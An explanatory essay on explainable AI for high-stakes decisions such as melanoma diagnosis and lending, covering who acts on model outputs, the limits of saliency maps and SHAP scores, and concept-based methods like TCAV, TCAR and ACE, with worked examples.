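# Why people who rely on machine learning for high-stakes decisions need concept-level explanations

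## Who acts on a model's output, and what must an explanation let them do?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose details come from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Its builders collect past cases with known answers, such as photographs of skin lesions with the confirmed diagnoses. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the function, often millions of them, until the outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. The trained model computes an output for a new case from its features, which are input values such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a letter or the columns of a table. The output is usually a score or a probability, and practitioners call it a prediction even when it concerns the present.

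No one chose the numbers inside a trained model individually, so a person cannot simply read them to find out why a case scored high. An explanation is a statement, in terms a person can understand, of why a case scored high or how the model behaves over many cases. The research field that produces and tests explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI).

A dermatologist photographs a patient's mole through a magnifying lens, and a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, computes a score for melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths. She then has to decide whether to cut the mole out, check it again in a few months or leave it alone. A loan officer sees a credit model's estimate of the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and has to decide whether to lend.

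Models already inform decisions like these, though unevenly. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) describes growing use in healthcare, housing, finance and education, and examines a deployed system that helps child-welfare workers identify children at risk of violence. *Human-centered AI as a framework* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024), a review of diagnostic tools for cancer, discusses a study in which dermatologists recorded their own estimate and plan for each skin lesion, then saw the output of a commercial program, Moleanalyzer pro, and could revise. Unnecessary removals of benign moles fell by 19.2%. The review also reports that clinical adoption of cancer-imaging tools is limited so far and that the tools typically lose accuracy on real-world data.

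### What makes a decision high-stakes

In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001) define a high-stakes decision as one that could cause large financial or emotional losses and is very hard to reverse. Both cases above meet this definition. A melanoma that a doctor dismisses can spread before anyone looks again, and a family whose loan a bank wrongly refuses may lose a house to another buyer.

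Kunreuther and colleagues had in mind people deciding on their own behalf, such as a homeowner weighing flood insurance. The dermatologist and the loan officer decide about somebody else, who bears much of the loss. This adds a third mark, which is that someone has to answer for the decision. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met specific standards, so that others can hold someone responsible if it did not. In medicine, the doctor is still the one held responsible. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason informed clinicians will be wary of a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

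The evidence is mixed on whether high stakes make people more careful. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review of what shapes decisions made with a language model's help, links importance, irreversibility and accountability to more analytical thinking. Kunreuther and colleagues, however, conclude that the prospect of a catastrophic error does little to stop people from using rules of thumb. In one experiment they cite, only 22% of participants asked for any information about probabilities before judging risky managerial decisions. Practice may explain part of the conflict, since Kunreuther and colleagues were concerned with rare choices that offer little feedback, whereas a dermatologist examines moles routinely. But *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* also reports that people tend to rely too heavily on decision aids as tasks get harder. A probability shown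 on its own may therefore do little to make people think carefully.

### Four roles and what each can do

Several people have an interest in the same output but can act on it in different ways. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort them by what they know and what they want. Doctors and bankers know their field well but the technology poorly, and the reverse is true of developers. Auditors know some of both. Patients and customers typically know little of either, although the decision is about them. The table shows these roles in the two cases.

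| Role | With the melanoma classifier | With the credit model | Action open to them | Scope of explanation they need first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Dermatologist | Loan officer | Accept or override one output | One case |
| Auditor | Hospital quality team, regulator | Internal risk team, regulator | Find a fault and get it fixed | Many cases |
| Affected person | Patient | Applicant | Challenge the decision | One case |
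| Developer | Engineers who trained the classifier | Engineers who trained the credit model | Change the model | Many cases |

Dhar and colleagues point out that roles can overlap, since a developer who checks a model before release is acting as an auditor. Auditors may also work outside the organisation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists auditors and regulators among the external parties who may demand rigorous documentation that a system meets legal and ethical standards.

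Decision-makers also need explanations so they can defend their choices afterwards. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) lists this need alongside the need to decide whether and how to act. A dermatologist who removes a mole because a screen showed a score of 0.82 has a poor answer if the patient asks why.

Problems often start when people in one role hand an explanation to people in another. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have made the model transparent. The recipients then ask why one variable outranks another, how the output would change if they took an action available to them, and whether the data are reliable in all operating conditions. The ranking answers none of these questions, so the recipients may still dismiss the model as a black box, even if the engineers' work is technically sound.

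### When an explanation is one that a person can act on

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as a decision that a person would not have taken without the insight into the model. This definition is a good start but too broad. Suppose the classifier is wrong about a mole, and a fluent explanation persuades the dermatologist to follow it against her own correct judgement. Her decision counts as an action under this definition, even though the explanation left her worse off.

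A stricter definition avoids this. A person can act on an explanation if it changes which of the actions open to her is *justified*. Suppose the classifier's score is 0.82 and the dermatologist had thought the mole harmless. If the explanation is that the score rests on black dots at the edge of the lesion, she can check for them. She may find dots she had missed, which gives her a reason to accept the output, or find that the "dots" are specks of dirt on the lens, which gives her a reason to override it. If the explanation is only that the lesion's appearance raised the score, she has no new reason to do either.

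On most days the dots will be real, and she will do what she would have done without the explanation. This does not count against the explanation, because different content would have justified a different action. The content must also be true of the model, a property researchers call faithfulness. A false account of what the model computed can make an override look justified when it is not.

The word "justified" is needed because much of what people do with an explanation is mental. Mansi and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, showed each a scenario and a mock-up of a recommendation system, and asked what they would do with the information in it. Their answers included 60 kinds of action. Mental actions, such as understanding, comparing or trusting, came up 2,190 times, compared with 200 uses of the system itself and 270 steps in the outside world, such as ringing a pharmacist.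 One doctor, asked how they would respond to learning which variables the model used, answered "I think I would trust the application more" and added that this was hardly an active verb. Participants were only saying what they would do, and the mock-up did not respond to them, so the counts don't show how people behave on a ward. They do suggest that the most common effect of an explanation is a change in belief, which can be for better or worse, since more trust is a gain only if the model is trustworthy.

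To act on an explanation, people need authority as well as information. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, warns that explanations without control can frustrate users, and that attempts to intervene on a model go wrong when nobody has settled which actions are feasible and authorised. If a bank forbids overrides, even the best explanation is of little use to a loan officer, though it may give them something to tell the applicant.

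### One output or the whole model

A model *f* takes the features *x* of one case and returns an output *f*(*x*). A local explanation is about *f*(*x*) for a single *x*, such as why a particular mole scored 0.82. A global explanation is about *f* over a class or a whole dataset, such as what tends to raise the melanoma score across ten thousand photographs.

Local explanations, which cover a single case, and global explanations, which cover a model's general behaviour, cannot replace each other. An auditor who sees one photograph in which a ruler beside the lesion raised the score must look across many cases to learn whether this happens regularly. A dermatologist may know that the classifier usually relies on irregular borders, but not whether it did so for the patient in front of her. Chanda and colleagues likewise regard analysis of concepts over a whole dataset as well suited to quality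 assurance but unsuitable for helping with a diagnosis, where the doctor has to judge the machine's suggestion for each lesion. Dhar and colleagues argue more generally that global methods serve developers and auditors, while local ones serve decision-makers and the people affected.

This is roughly right, but in practice roles do not match scopes so neatly. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when she first learns to use it, and the reasoning for one patient when she treats that patient. The interview study *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that the main users of local explanations were engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release, and that few end users saw them. That finding is seven years old, and habits may have changed. An applicant may also need more than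 an explanation of her own case, because that alone cannot confirm a suspicion that the bank's model marks down everyone from her district.

The same person uses explanations of single predictions and of the model as a whole, and she must be able to apply what she learns from one to the other. Suppose the hospital's quality team finds that the classifier misjudges grey patterns on facial moles. The dermatologist can use this warning only if the explanation for today's patient also shows whether grey patterns mattered, so both explanations must use the same terms. Most methods don't allow this, because they score the importance of each feature in one case, and a pixel's score in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

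### What a concept is

A concept is a unit of meaning that people recognise and that recurs from case to case, such as "striped" or "irregular border". A single pixel is not a concept, because the same position in the frame can show healthy skin in one photograph and the middle of a mole in another. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that she cannot learn this from a list of active pixels.

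Dermatologists had concepts for describing skin lesions long before anyone trained a classifier. Chanda and colleagues' list for melanoma includes grey patterns, thick branched lines, and black dots or globules at the edge of the lesion. Their list for harmless moles includes a single pattern in a single colour. Their system estimates each characteristic separately and outputs "melanoma" when it finds at least two from the melanoma list, so the doctor receives both a diagnosis and the signs it is based on.

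In text, a concept can cover phrases that have no words in common. "I was made redundant", "my contract ended" and "between jobs at the moment" in three letters to a bank all express job loss. In a table, a concept can combine columns. Monthly repayments, card balances and income are three features that together give the applicant's debt burden, which is what a loan officer talks about with colleagues. However, a column such as annual income is both a feature and something that people already recognise, so a concept explanation adds less there than it does with pixels.

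A dermatologist knows what a pigment network looks like, but her patient probably does not. Mansi and colleagues found that even professionals used different terms from researchers. The doctors and teachers in the study did not separate the model from its explanation or from the buttons around it, and called the whole thing "the system". A vocabulary that suits the decision-maker may therefore need translating before the affected person can use it.

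### Three claims

Supporters of concept explanations can point to an action for each role. Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and on validation, which is how well the evidence shows that the action helps. Work can be highly concrete but poorly validated. Three claims about concept explanations are concrete enough to test.

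The claim about auditing is that an auditor who sees which concepts a model used over many cases will find faults that accuracy figures and importance scores do not reveal. Finding a fault the auditor already knew about only weakly supports this claim.

The claim about warranted trust is that a decision-maker who sees the model's concepts should follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues measured higher trust among clinicians who saw explanations, but a general rise in trust would not establish this claim, since clinicians might also be following the model more often when it is wrong.

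The last claim is that a concept gives the affected person a reason to contest a decision, in a procedure that can change it. This differs from an older sense of "actionable" that Orgad and colleagues describe, in which an explanation shows people what to change to get a different result next time. For example, a loan applicant who learns that her debt burden was too high can pay some of it off before she reapplies, but if she learns that the bank's figure includes a card she closed two years ago, she has grounds to challenge the refusal itself.

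## Why are importance scores for single cases hard to act on?

Most explanation tools produce importance scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to the output for one case. A loan application with twenty columns gets twenty scores, and a photograph gets one for every pixel. Software usually displays a photograph's scores as a heat map on top of it, which researchers call a saliency map. There are many formulas for calculating importance scores, but most of the common ones are based on two ideas.

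### Two ways to compute a score

One idea is to ask how much the output would move if a feature changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for image classifiers. If *S*(*x*) is the model's score for a class on image *x*, the importance of pixel *i* is the steepness of *S* in the direction of that pixel:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

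A colour pixel has three values, each with its own slope, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three slopes. A single backward pass through the network yields every slope, so the map takes very little time to compute.

The other idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and call the result SHAP. Let *F* be the set of all features, and let *v*(*S*) be the output to expect from the model when only the features in *S* are known. The importance of feature *i* is then

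$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected output when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of adding features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, so the sum is the average change over all orders.

A toy credit model shows how the two differ. It computes risk points as 0.4*d* + 0.2*dm*, where *d* is the percentage of income spent on debt repayments and *m* is the number of payments missed last year. The average applicant has *d* = 25 and *m* = 1. One applicant has *d* = 50 and *m* = 3, which gives her 50 points. If the two features vary independently, the expected outputs are as follows.

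| What is known about the applicant | Expected risk points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Repayments only | 30 |
| Missed payments only | 25 |
| Both | 50 |

Repayments add 15 points if they are added first and 25 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is 20. Missed payments add 10 if first and 20 if second, so their value is 15. Together they account for the 35 points that separate her score from the average. The slopes rank the two features in the opposite order, because for this applicant one more percentage point of repayments adds 1 risk point and one more missed payment adds 10.

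Both rankings are correct. The slopes measure how much a small change in each factor would move her score, and the Shapley values divide the gap between her score and the average among the factors. A loan officer who sees only a bar chart headed "most important factors" can't tell which of these it shows.

Shapley values have a strong theoretical case. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have three sensible properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Calculating the scores exactly requires every subset of features, and twenty features have over a million subsets, so software uses a sample of them.

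Three other methods appear in the evidence below. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the case. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the case, then multiplies each input's average slope by how much that input changed along the path.

### Where the model looked, but not what it saw

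Suppose the melanoma classifier scores a mole at 0.82 and the saliency map highlights the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist looks there and finds black dots, a recognised sign of melanoma. She will assume that the classifier responded to the dots, but the map doesn't prove this, and the classifier may have responded to the colour of the surrounding skin. The map marks a region but the user has to supply the reason it mattered, a problem Chanda and colleagues call the interpretability gap.

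She is no better off if the region contains no recognised sign, because then she has nothing to check. If it contains both a real sign and a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, she cannot tell whether the output is based on the sign or on a spurious correlation. In each case, she still doesn't know from the map whether to accept the output or override it. Yet most explanations in the field are of this kind. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 29 studies that explained classifiers of magnified skin images. Of these, 27 used methods applied after training, mostly without any named signs.

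The maps do carry information about location. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in an international competition, although they had not trained their network on object positions. The boxes were wrong for 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on positions. Location alone can also justify an override. If the map highlights only a ruler in the corner, the dermatologist needs no further detail. The missing detail matters most when a real sign and a misleading one lie close together.

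Some critics would give up on explaining single outputs and rely on thorough testing instead. Chanda and colleagues agree about the testing but argue that clinicians' trust is justified only if they can also see the model's reasoning. A dermatologist can't tell from a validation study's error rate whether the model is wrong about today's patient.

Recent work tries to name the regions. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) start from a list of attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a bird, and use a separate segmentation model to find examples of each. They use these examples to find where the classifier itself registers the attribute in a new photograph, then blank out that area and measure the relative drop in the class's probability. The user sees each attribute's name, location and weight.

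Elisha and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on photographs of birds, dogs and everyday objects. Medical images may be harder. Blanking an area removes everything in it, so dots that overlap a pen mark would still share one weight with it. The pen mark would also go unnamed unless someone had listed it beforehand.

### Reading one's own beliefs into a map

When an explanation leaves a gap, users may fill it with what they already think. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review, calls this confirmation bias and warns that people tend to interpret explanations favourably even when the model is inaccurate. Researchers can test whether people misread saliency maps only if they know what the model's predictions are actually based on.

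In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each one. In one training set the caption always named the object. In others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. The networks could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers tested each one on photographs without captions. If a network remained accurate, it had been using the picture.

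They then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person did six tasks, covering three objects and two kinds of saliency map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they saw four photographs with their saliency maps, used ten-point scales to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and rated their confidence.

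The maps correctly conveyed whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cabs, the picture mattered more, but participants who saw maps from the network with reliable captions thought the caption did. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not.

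The result counts against saliency maps, but it is narrower than it sounds. The participants were not experts, and each saw only four photographs per task, whereas an auditor could look at hundreds. Nobody recorded the participants' prior beliefs, so the experiment shows that they confidently misread the maps but doesn't prove that confirmation bias was the cause. Kim and colleagues also compared the participants' answers with scores computed by their own concept method, TCAV, but did not ask people to interpret those scores.

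A defender of the maps could also argue that people are bad at judging total brightness by eye. Software could report the total importance score for the caption and for the rest of the picture, which would remove some of the guesswork if the scores were reliable.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used importance scores at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

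The researchers then measured how much six methods disagreed on four datasets. On a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven columns, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has twenty columns. For news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position.

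On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP scored whole regions and ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that scoring larger units may reduce disagreement. This is plausible but not established, because the two pairs differed in method as well as in unit size.

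As the toy credit model showed, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. But a user can benefit from the disagreement only if she knows what each method measures, and practitioners mostly don't seem to choose on that basis. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

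*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more closely. A bank would then get fewer contradictory charts, but two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model.

### Maps of a scrambled model

A more basic test is whether a map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If a method produces much the same map either way, the map cannot explain what the network learned.

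Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer and gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

The signed scores from Integrated Gradients soon lost all correlation with the originals, but the map still showed the outline of a bird long after the network could no longer recognise one. A person judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a sound explanation.

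Later papers defend some of the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responds to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the check depends on the images. In its experiments, each image combined several objects, and different models were trained to name different ones. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation now passed the check.

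A method that fails a test on one set of images may still be useful elsewhere. Passing the test doesn't show that its importance maps are faithful either, because nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary photograph would look like.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from the scores how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

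Suppose the user wants to distinguish two behaviours near the case, such as "risk rises with this feature" and "risk falls with it". She may apply any rule she likes to the scores. Call her rule's worst success rate on models of the first kind its specificity, and its worst success rate on models of the second kind its sensitivity. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

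A coin flip, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

Even in a model with one feature, an importance score may not show whether changing that feature would change the output. Suppose risk is 10 points for anyone who spends less than 25% of income on repayments, 30 points for anyone who spends more than 30%, and rises in a straight line in between. If the average is 20, completeness requires each applicant's score to equal her output minus 20. An applicant at 40% gets a score of +10, yet cutting her repayments to 35% would change nothing. An applicant at 27.5% gets a score of zero, although even a small cut in her repayments would lower her risk. The score depends on how the model treats people very different from the applicant, which can change while its behaviour near her stays the same.

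The theorem assumes that the features vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with a simple bent line elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most methods give correct answers for linear models.

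The theorem does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME because they are not both complete and linear, and the gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes. The theorem is also only about guarantees, so a rule may still work well on a particular bank's model, but no one can tell from the scores alone whether it does.

Because the scores might be more reliable on real models than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. The simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

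The errors can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials whose researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Shapley values were built to divide up a difference from the average, and they do this exactly, but people go wrong when they use them to predict what would happen if something changed.

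A more direct way to see how a feature affects the output is to change the feature and run the model again. In the toy credit model, lowering repayments from 50 to 40 lowers the applicant's risk from 50 points to 40, which anyone can see without an importance score. Images require many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of sensitive models, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

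### Thousands of cases and still no rule

Averaging importance scores across photographs doesn't give an auditor a general picture of how a model works, because the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. Suppose the pixel in row 120, column 80 scores 0.9 where it shows black dots, 0.1 where it shows healthy skin and 0.8 where it shows a ruler. The average, 0.6, describes a position in the frame, not a feature that a dermatologist could look for. The average map over ten thousand photographs would mostly be a blur where moles tend to sit.

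Reading saliency maps one at a time is slow and may still not show how important a concept is to a class. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs whose maps highlight the ears to different degrees. They ask how important ears are to the class "cat", but the maps don't include a score for ears.

Averaging scores works for features that stay in one place. If a hospital's scanner printed a label in the same corner of every image and the classifier relied on it, that corner would stand out in the average. Elisha and colleagues average scores by name instead of position, so the scores for "blue eyes" in many photographs of huskies can add up wherever the eyes are.

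Tables are better suited to combining scores across cases, because a column such as "missed payments" means the same thing for every applicant. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the usual practice of averaging the absolute values of each column's Shapley scores over the dataset and ignoring columns with a small average. A risk team can use these averages to see which columns matter most overall. But absolute values discard direction, so a column that raises risk for half the applicants and lowers it for the rest can look the same as one that raises it for everybody.

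A deeper problem is that when columns are correlated, models with nearly identical outputs can have very different importance scores. Suppose card balance and monthly repayments, each measured on a scale where the average is zero, rise and fall almost in step. One model computes risk as 10 times the balance, another as 10 times the repayments, and a third as 5 times each. Their outputs are practically identical. SHAP software often treats columns as independent. For an applicant at 2 on both scales, it then gives balance and repayments scores of 20 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 20 for the second, and 10 and 10 for the third. If the bank retrains its model, the column with the highest score may change while the decisions stay the same.

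Accounting for the correlation gives both columns a score of 10 in all three models. But then a column that the first model never uses gets half the credit, a fault that Bilodeau and colleagues note in earlier work on this version of SHAP. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable when columns are correlated, because no ranking of them can have three desirable properties at once, including faithfulness and stability. The core argument needs only the fact that equally good models can rely on different columns.

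*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for very simple functions, where one group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed. The three credit models show why, since the scores for balance and repayments differ between them but always add up to 20.

Somebody still has to decide which features belong together. A loan officer could group these two columns immediately because both measure debt, but no fixed list of pixels could represent an irregular border in every image.

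## How are scores from many cases summarised into shared concepts?

An irregular border falls on different pixels in every photograph, so most methods look for concepts inside the network instead of in the image. Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list of numbers, called its activation. Two photographs of striped animals may have no matching pixels and still produce similar activations in a later layer. A person who works out what the similarity represents can describe it once and use the description for every case.

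### A concept as a direction

Kim and colleagues proposed a concept method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which starts with examples that a person chooses. To test for stripes, the person collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then runs both sets through the trained network. At a chosen layer, each photograph produces one activation, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the layer. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written *v*, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length 1.

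The next step links the direction to the output. Let *a* be the activation for photograph *x*, and let *h*(*a*) be the score for "zebra" that the remaining layers compute from it. The directional derivative

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activation moves slightly in the striped direction. Saliency maps use the same kind of slope, but for one pixel at a time. The TCAV score then summarises a whole class. If *X* is the set of zebra photographs,

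$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X : S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

which is the share of zebra photographs whose zebra score would rise.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the striped direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains three photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the class score | Derivative along *v* | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | No |
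| C | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 | Yes |

Two of the three derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Photograph C's 0.04 counts as much as photograph A's 0.6, although the effect is fifteen times smaller. A score of 2/3 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for two thirds of the output. An auditor who ranks concepts by TCAV score could rank a concept with a small positive effect in every case above one with a large positive effect in half of them.

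Kim and colleagues note that a different summary could use the size of the derivatives. The average in this example is about 0.15, but almost all of that comes from photograph A, which an auditor couldn't tell from the average alone. Looking at the full list of derivatives would be safer.

The derivative measures what would happen if the activation became slightly more "striped", whether or not the photograph contains any stripes. A concept can therefore score highly for a class in which it rarely appears.

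### Checking that a direction means something

Any set of photographs, even a random one, will produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test ruled it out.

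The test removes noise, but it can't detect whether the examples share something other than the intended concept. If all of a hospital's examples of black dots came from one clinic's camera, the direction might represent the camera, and the scores could still be consistent. Sorting photographs by how closely their activations align with the direction is a partial check. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the direction was closely related to business clothes.

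TCAV is easy to apply to an existing model because it requires no retraining and can work with only a few examples. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, which agreed with earlier work. In their experiment with captions written into photographs, the TCAV scores closely matched how much each network used the picture or the caption. This is good evidence that the scores are faithful, though the experiment involved only two very distinct concepts.

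The researchers also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use scored highly and an irrelevant one did not. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade also scored highly, and the model often gave grade 2 to eyes that were grade 1. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on that sign, but TCAV gave her no way to do so.

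### When one direction is not enough

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate the examples of a concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because training teaches a network to separate classes, not concepts. They give the example of stripes, which both zebras and tigers have.

A layer can distinguish four species and still have no single direction for "striped". Suppose it represents each animal with two numbers, with zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but no line can separate the zebras and tigers from the lions and cows, because the point halfway between the zebras and the tigers is also halfway between the lions and the cows.

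Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one that can enclose several separate clusters. They call the enclosed area a concept activation region. Their class score, TCAR, is the share of the class's cases whose activations fall inside the region. They report that these regions describe more accurately where concepts lie, and that the scores agree better with people's labels.

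Unlike TCAV, TCAR measures how often a class and a concept occur together in the activations, and its formula doesn't involve the model's output. Grass could have a TCAR score near 1 for cows even if the model's output would be the same for a cow on a beach. An auditor can use TCAR to find out which concepts the network's activations represent, but she needs something like TCAV's derivative to find out which ones affected the output.

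### Letting software propose the concepts

With either of these methods, the auditor has to think of a concept before she can test it. If she never thinks of rulers, she will never learn that rulers matter. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, developed a method called ACE that finds candidates itself. They set three requirements for a concept:

- Meaningfulness: an example makes sense by itself, and different people attach similar meanings to it.
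- Coherency: the examples resemble each other and differ from the examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the concept's presence is necessary for the model to predict the class correctly.

ACE starts with photographs of one class. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. Software cuts each photograph up three times, into 15 large segments, 50 medium ones and 80 small ones, which makes 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class. Small segments tend to capture colours and textures, and larger ones capture parts and whole objects.

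The software then resizes each segment to the model's input size, fills the surroundings with grey and computes its activation in a late layer. A standard algorithm called K-means sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations. Ghorbani and colleagues keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group and discard the rest as outliers. They also drop groups whose segments come from only one or a few photographs, because grass that appears in a single picture of a police van is not a general feature of police vans. Finally, they compute a TCAV score for each remaining group.

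Each class gets a list of picture groups ranked by importance. The software doesn't name the groups, so a person has to look at each one and decide what it shows. For police vans, the important groups included tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant.

### What the tests of ACE measured

To test whether the concepts were coherent, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one did not belong. They answered correctly 99% of the time for concepts discovered by ACE and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. With 15 questions of each kind, the gap is only 0.3 questions, so the discovered concepts were about as coherent as the hand-labelled ones.

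In a test of meaningfulness, 30 participants chose between four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and they picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average about 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This much disagreement would cause trouble in a hospital, where two doctors who gave the same group of segments different names might draw different conclusions from its score.

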